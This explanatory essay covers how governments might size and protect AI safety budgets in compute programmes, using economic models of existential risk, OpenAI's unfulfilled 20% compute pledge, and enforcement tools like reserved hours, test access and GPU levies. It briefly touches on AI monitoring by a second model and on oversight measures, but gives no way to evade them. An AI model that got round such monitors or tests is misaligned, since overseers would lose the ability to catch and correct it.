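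As in his model of competing laboratories, Gan's safety function depends on safety's share of compute, not on the total. This affects the 25.5-month estimate, which uses the model's calculation of how much matched research reduces risk. The estimates of 18.9 and 31.8 months do not use the safety function; they depend on how fast the follower can catch up and on the payoffs and costs Gan assumed.

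## How to set a safety budget for a compute programme and make it hold

A government can set a safety budget by estimating what a lower risk is worth, or by reserving a fixed share of a programme's money or computing time. Such estimates can justify spending far more than any country does now, but they depend on numbers nobody has measured. A fixed share is easier to enforce if the rule states what it is a share of. The estimates come from formal models, while the evidence on shares and enforcement comes from a handful of pledges, laws and programmes.

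### What a lower risk is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what people alive today should pay to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone, giving no weight to future generations. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. This is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000), but it protects all of a person's remaining years. Spread over ten years, it is about 12% of GDP a year.

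The Covid-19 pandemic is a rough comparison. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mainly by cutting back economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones claims only that societies will give up a lot to avoid a risk of this size, not that 4% was the right amount.

Safety spending removes only part of a risk, so the value has to be adjusted for what the money achieves. The best level of spending satisfies

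safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is about 180 years of an average person's consumption. If effectiveness is 0.01, which Jones considers a plausible minimum, and the risk is 1%, the formula gives 1.8%.

His full model starts with a 1% risk that materialises after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With these assumptions, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

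| Change to the baseline | Recommended spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5 |

More effective safety work can raise the recommended amount, because more spending becomes worthwhile, or lower it, because a smaller budget is enough. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values for the main assumptions. The average recommendation was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations the best amount was zero, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

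#### An apparent error in the percentages

The percentages in the March 2025 version of the paper seem too high. At $10 million a life, removing the whole 1% risk would be worth about 12% of GDP a year for ten years. Spending can remove only half of that risk, so no more than 6% could be worthwhile, but the model's recommended level is 15.8%. That level would take about $134,000 per person over ten years to lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 per person.

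The likely cause is that the model measures spending in ten-year blocks of GDP but the value of life in single years of consumption, which overstates the value of life relative to spending by a factor of ten. If so, the ten-year results are correct for risks ten times as high. Recommended spending would then be 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 5%, and 15.8% at a risk of 10%.

In the corrected model, optimal spending is zero at a 1% risk. Spending the first 1% of a year's GDP would remove about 0.7% of the removable risk, which is worth only 0.4% of a year's GDP after discounting. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The case for very large spending therefore holds at those estimates, but not at a 1% risk with Jones's baseline view of the returns.

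The simpler formula has the same problem. Its 1.8% is a share of one year's consumption, so spread over ten years it comes to 0.18% a year. For the United States that is still about $50 billion a year, or about 5,000 times the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The abstract of the published version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), repeats that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios.

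#### What nobody has measured

The returns to safety spending matter as much as the risk, but there are no good data on them. Jones's baseline implies that spending 0.1% of a year's GDP, almost $30 billion in the United States, would remove only 0.07% of the removable risk. A security engineer who knows that a developer's model weights are badly protected might expect a much larger effect from the first billion dollars and a much smaller one from the hundredth. The model's single smooth curve can't represent both well, so it is a poor guide to the size of a first budget. Jones acknowledged in an interview with Gilson (2026) that he could not give the exact right number.

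*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) estimates that a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a risk of even about 1%. The calculation assumes that this spending buys complete safety and that the economy then grows by 30% a year. The 10% is therefore the value of perfect protection under optimistic assumptions about AI, and an actual safety programme would be worth less.

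A single country also gets only a small part of the benefit of its safety research. Britain has less than 1% of the world's people, so a ministry that counts only British lives would value British research that lowers a worldwide risk at less than a hundredth of its worth to the world. In Jones's model, the same people pay for safety and receive all the benefit, so his percentages fit a group of countries acting together better than one acting alone.

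### Why richer societies may buy more safety

Growth can make a society more willing to pay for safety. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a planner who divides an economy's potential consumption between ordinary use and safety. Better technology raises both potential consumption and existential risk. As people get richer, they value an extra dollar of consumption less, and they value survival more because their lives are better. In the paper's main example, someone four times as rich values an extra dollar only an eighth as much.

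The planner therefore spends nothing on safety at first and lets the danger rise. Later the planner spends a growing share on safety and the danger falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution. In the example, the annual risk is 0.1% today and peaks in about 25 years. Potential consumption grows by 2% a year. Once safety spending is well under way, actual consumption grows by only 0.8% a year, because the rest of the growth goes to safety, and the annual risk falls by 0.4% a year. The chance of long-term survival is 65%.

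The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If it loses value below a certain rate, the danger never falls fast enough and a catastrophe is eventually certain. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

This does not mean that a compute programme will produce its own safety budget. The model is about broad economic growth, and data centres cost a great deal before they make anyone richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which a dangerous technology advances faster while safety improves at its old pace, and survival becomes impossible. They also assume that policy is close to the best possible. When the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them, they find that faster growth can raise or lower the total risk. A minister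 could use the model to argue that a country made richer by AI should spend more on safety, but the model does not show that the country will do so.

### A third of research budgets, a fifth of compute

Setting safety spending as a fixed share of the budget avoids the need to estimate the risk. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, which it says would be comparable to what they spend on making AI more capable. The paper doesn't derive the figure from a model, but it points out that only an estimated 1 to 3% of publications on AI are about safety, and that bigger AI models alone will not solve problems such as detecting false but convincing answers.

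Bengio and colleagues' one-third target applies to research budgets, not data centre construction. It would require about £530 million of UK Research and Innovation's £1.6 billion for AI over four years, compared with £240 million for the AI Security Institute. But the two sums don't cover the same work, because the target also includes reducing bias, representing more groups of people in AI development, and defending society against misuse. A funder could meet it with a lot of work that a strict count of safety investment would exclude.

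OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for AI safety in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI much smarter than people. Less than a year later it disbanded Superalignment, the team responsible for this work. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that the team never received the promised compute and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later put the team's share of compute at around 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware. These accounts rely largely on unnamed sources. OpenAI has since said that the pledge was to AI safety in general, not to that team.

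The wording made the pledge hard to enforce. Quartz notes that one of Fortune's sources did not know whether the pledge meant 20% each year for four years or 5% a year.

A pledge based on the compute "secured to date" would also have shrunk quickly as a share of OpenAI's total, which grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If the pledge meant 20% of the chips OpenAI had in July 2023, keeping it in full would have taken no more than about 1.2% of its compute by the end of 2025, or 0.3% under the 5% reading. A pledge meant to hold while compute grows has to be set as a share of current capacity and recalculated at least once a year.

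### How much safety researchers could use

About 1,100 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety in 2025. At $500,000 each per year, including overheads, employing all of them would cost $550 million a year. The corrected simple formula gives a budget of $50 billion a year, about 90 times as much. At its recent growth rate of 40% a year, the field would need more than 13 years to grow 90-fold, so most of a budget that size would have to go to something other than safety researchers.

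Some related work, such as protecting model weights, repairing widely used software and preparing for biological attacks, could absorb more money sooner because it can employ engineers and scientists who are not AI safety specialists. The same budget could pay for training new researchers, although a supervisor can train only a few people at a time. A plan that starts near the field's present capacity and grows each year is likely to waste less than one that starts at its final size.

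The limit on compute is less clear. A fifth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would have been about 340,000 H100-equivalents, or more than 500 for each of the roughly 600 people doing technical safety work worldwide. Few researchers could use that many chips on experiments they design themselves. Automated work can use far more, for instance when AI agents search for security flaws around the clock or a second model checks everything the first one does. And if Fortune's account is right, OpenAI's safety team wanted much more compute than it got. So safety researchers could be short of chips even though, for now, they couldn't use a full fifth well.

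A public programme can find the right amount of safety compute by watching demand. If safety projects wait months for time on the largest machine, their allocation is too small. If they leave a third of their hours unused for a year, more chips will not help, and the money should go to researchers or engineers. The programme should count hours on the newest chips separately, because a project that needs 1,000 of those chips at once cannot run on the same number of hours scattered across older machines.

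### When to spend it, and whose time to use

Safety work may be worth more early in a programme than late. Gan adapts the 18-month scenario from his model of competing laboratories to a single laboratory, and compares ways of moving compute to safety. The figures show how the model behaves and are not forecasts.

| Safety share, with the extra taken from customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
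| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 26% at first, then 5% | 52% |
| Over a third at first, then lowered in steps | 51% |

Customers lose the same total value of service in each of the last three rows. Early safety research gives better results because its discoveries lower the danger for the rest of the period. It also takes less service away from customers, because the early chips and models would have served fewer of them.

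In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, by contrast, the planner waits and spends more on safety later. The results differ because Gan assumes that the danger ends when the laboratory reaches its goal, that customers value services the same at every date, and that the benefit of safety research depends on its share of compute, not on the amount. A programme with a known end date is closer to Gan's case, so a programme without one should be more cautious about cutting the safety share after a strong start.

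A government that can't predict how useful safety research will be may still do well with a simple rule that sets constant shares in advance. In Gan's tests, this did nearly as well as choosing the shares after learning how well safety research works. The exception was safety work that also makes models more capable, because such work changes how much a rule costs and therefore which rules the government can afford.

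The extra time can come from customers or from research on stronger models. Taking it from customers reduces their service immediately. Taking it from research delays both better models and the day when the research chips become free to serve customers. In the main case, taking time from customers does less harm overall if they would get more than 63.5% of the compute after the research ends. Otherwise research should contribute too, and contribute more as the safety budget grows, because each further cut in service hurts customers more than the last. At one leading developer, at least 73% of compute spending in 2026 went to something other than paying customers, so by Gan's measure, taking time from research would do less harm there. On a public machine, the nearest equivalent is to take safety hours mainly from a few very large training projects, if those projects use most of the machine.

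### A public programme that grows twentyfold

Suppose a public programme has 5,000 H100-equivalents and reserves 250 of them (5%) for safety. The other 4,750 then grow twentyfold, to 95,000. In Jensen and colleagues' model of competing developers, the safety compute needed to keep the odds of disaster constant grows as a power of the compute used for performance. Safety compute would therefore have to grow about 89-fold (20^1.5) if the power is 1.5, or about 4.5-fold (20^0.5) if it is 0.5.

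The safety reserve would have to grow from 250 to about 22,400 H100-equivalents in the first case and to 1,120 in the second. At $32,000 per H100-equivalent, the cost for a site with Nvidia chips, the reserve would cost $715 million in the first case and $36 million in the second. The table shows the safety share of the whole programme after the expansion.

| Starting safety share | Power of 0.5 | Power of 1 | Power of 1.5 |
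|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 1% | 4.3% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 10% | 33% |

With a power of 1.5, even a programme that began at 5% would soon need nearly a fifth of its compute for safety. If its budget caps the total at 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 18,000 would go to safety and 82,000 to everything else, so ordinary users would get 17 times as much compute as before instead of 20. A reserve of 22,400 would also need almost 900 safety researchers at the starting rate of, say, 25 H100-equivalents each, which is not far below the number in the whole field in 2025.

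Tests on small models mostly gave powers between about 0.5 and 0.9, which would mean roughly 4 to 14 times as much safety compute. These results are a weak reason for a programme that trains very large models to choose the bottom of the range.

The rule fits a public research programme only loosely. Jensen and colleagues assume that each developer puts its performance compute into one system and tries to beat a rival. A public machine may instead run thousands of separate projects on medicine, climate or language, most of which never produce a powerful AI system. A machine with twenty times as many chips may just serve twenty times as many users. The programme also has no rival developer to beat, although it might be helping a company that does.

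It therefore makes more sense to apply the power to the largest single project than to the whole programme. If the largest training run grows only fourfold while the rest of the expansion serves more users, a power of 1.5 requires 8 times the safety compute for that project (4^1.5), rather than 89 times for the whole programme.

The rest of the safety budget can be set by listing the safety tasks and adding up the compute each one needs. In an expanded programme of 100,000 H100-equivalents, suppose that 30,000 run models for users and 60,000 train models. Monitoring with a second model a tenth of the size would take about 3,000. Testing takes well under 1% of training compute, so 600 should be enough. If the programme also reserves 2,000 for safety research, the total is 5,600, or 5.6% of the programme's compute. A programme that trains no large models could reserve less, and one that trains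 a model close to the most advanced in the world should use the steeper rule for that model.

### How to make the budget hold

A compute programme may cut its safety budget when money is short or a deadline is close. Five instruments make the budget harder to cut, and a programme can combine them.

**Reserved computing time.** The American agencies behind the Human Genome Project set aside 3 to 5% of the project's annual budget to study the ethical, legal and social effects of genetic research. A public computing centre can reserve hours in the same way. Because the centre controls its own schedule, a safety team would not have to ask a product manager for chips. The reserve can still fail if it consists of old hardware, as reportedly happened at OpenAI, or if users relabel ordinary work as safety research. Gan notes that an inspector can tell training from inference more easily than they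 can tell safety research from work on stronger models. The rule should state the share, the chip types and the yearly hours, and name an outside panel to decide which projects qualify. Unused hours can go to other users at short notice, so that nobody can blame the reserve for idle machines.

**Conditions on subsidised chips or sites.** Davies and Vipra recommend that governments explore conditions on who uses public compute and require environmental commitments from suppliers and users. Governments could add a safety condition to the same contracts. The United Arab Emirates set a partial precedent when it accepted security terms while seeking advanced American chips, though those terms protect the hardware from rivals and don't require model testing.

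Safety conditions on subsidised compute fail when they cost users more than the subsidy is worth. In India the state pays about Rs 50 of the hourly price of a GPU, so a start-up that uses 100,000 hours saves Rs 5 million, or about $54,000. If safety tests cost more than that, the start-up would be better off renting chips elsewhere. Small projects should only need to promise not to misuse the chips, while training runs above a stated size should require full testing.

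The government could match outside funding by adding a pound of public money for every pound that a company or foreign government gives to independent safety research. This spreads the cost among those who benefit, including other countries. The Alignment Project, which pools money from governments, companies and charities, is close to this model. A matching rule can fail if a company counts money it would have spent anyway, or gives computing credits valued at its own list price. The government should match cash in full and credits at what they cost the company to provide. It should also set aside some money that doesn't depend on matching, because companies are unlikely to pay for research that might embarrass them.

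**Test access as a condition of hosting.** A country could let a developer use a large data centre only if the national AI safety institute can test the models that run there. The nearest legal precedent is President Biden's revoked order on sharing safety test results, but it applied to developers wherever they trained their models. Britain's institute gets access through agreements with the major developers. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to require on-site access for outside auditors from the start of development, including the right to examine a model's inner workings and train it further.

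A host country has limited power to make developers give it access to their models for testing. A developer can train a model abroad and bring in only the finished version, after it has made the main decisions about the model's safety. It can also choose another host. Agreeing on access while the site is under construction is easiest for the developer, because a later dispute could delay the opening. Requiring access also achieves little if the host has no one qualified to run the tests. A small country could let another country's institute run them and share the results.

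Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs and spend the revenue on safety research. The revenue, and with it the safety budget, would rise automatically as compute grew. The largest American technology companies plan to spend up to $725 billion on data centres in 2026, and about two thirds of the cost of a site goes to servers and networking equipment. If all the spending took place in the United States, a 1% tax on that equipment would raise about $5 billion a year, nine times what it would cost to employ everyone now working on AI safety. A 0.1% tax would raise about $500 million, closer to what the field could use at present.

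American nuclear power plants followed a similar rule from 1983, paying a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour into a federal fund for disposing of their waste. The government never opened a permanent disposal site, and it stopped collecting the fee in 2014 after a court ruling. By then the fund held tens of billions of dollars. A safety levy could fail in the same way if the money arrives before anyone has a plan, or enough staff, to spend it.

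A safety rule can also tighten in steps as AI becomes more capable, as Anthropic's did until the company dropped its commitment to pause. Bengio and colleagues suggest putting such steps into law, so that strict rules apply automatically when AI reaches certain abilities and relax if progress slows. A compute programme should base its steps on the chips it has running rather than those on order, since announced sites often open late or not at all. One workable rule would be to release the money for the next data hall only after the safety team for the present one has its staff and computing time.
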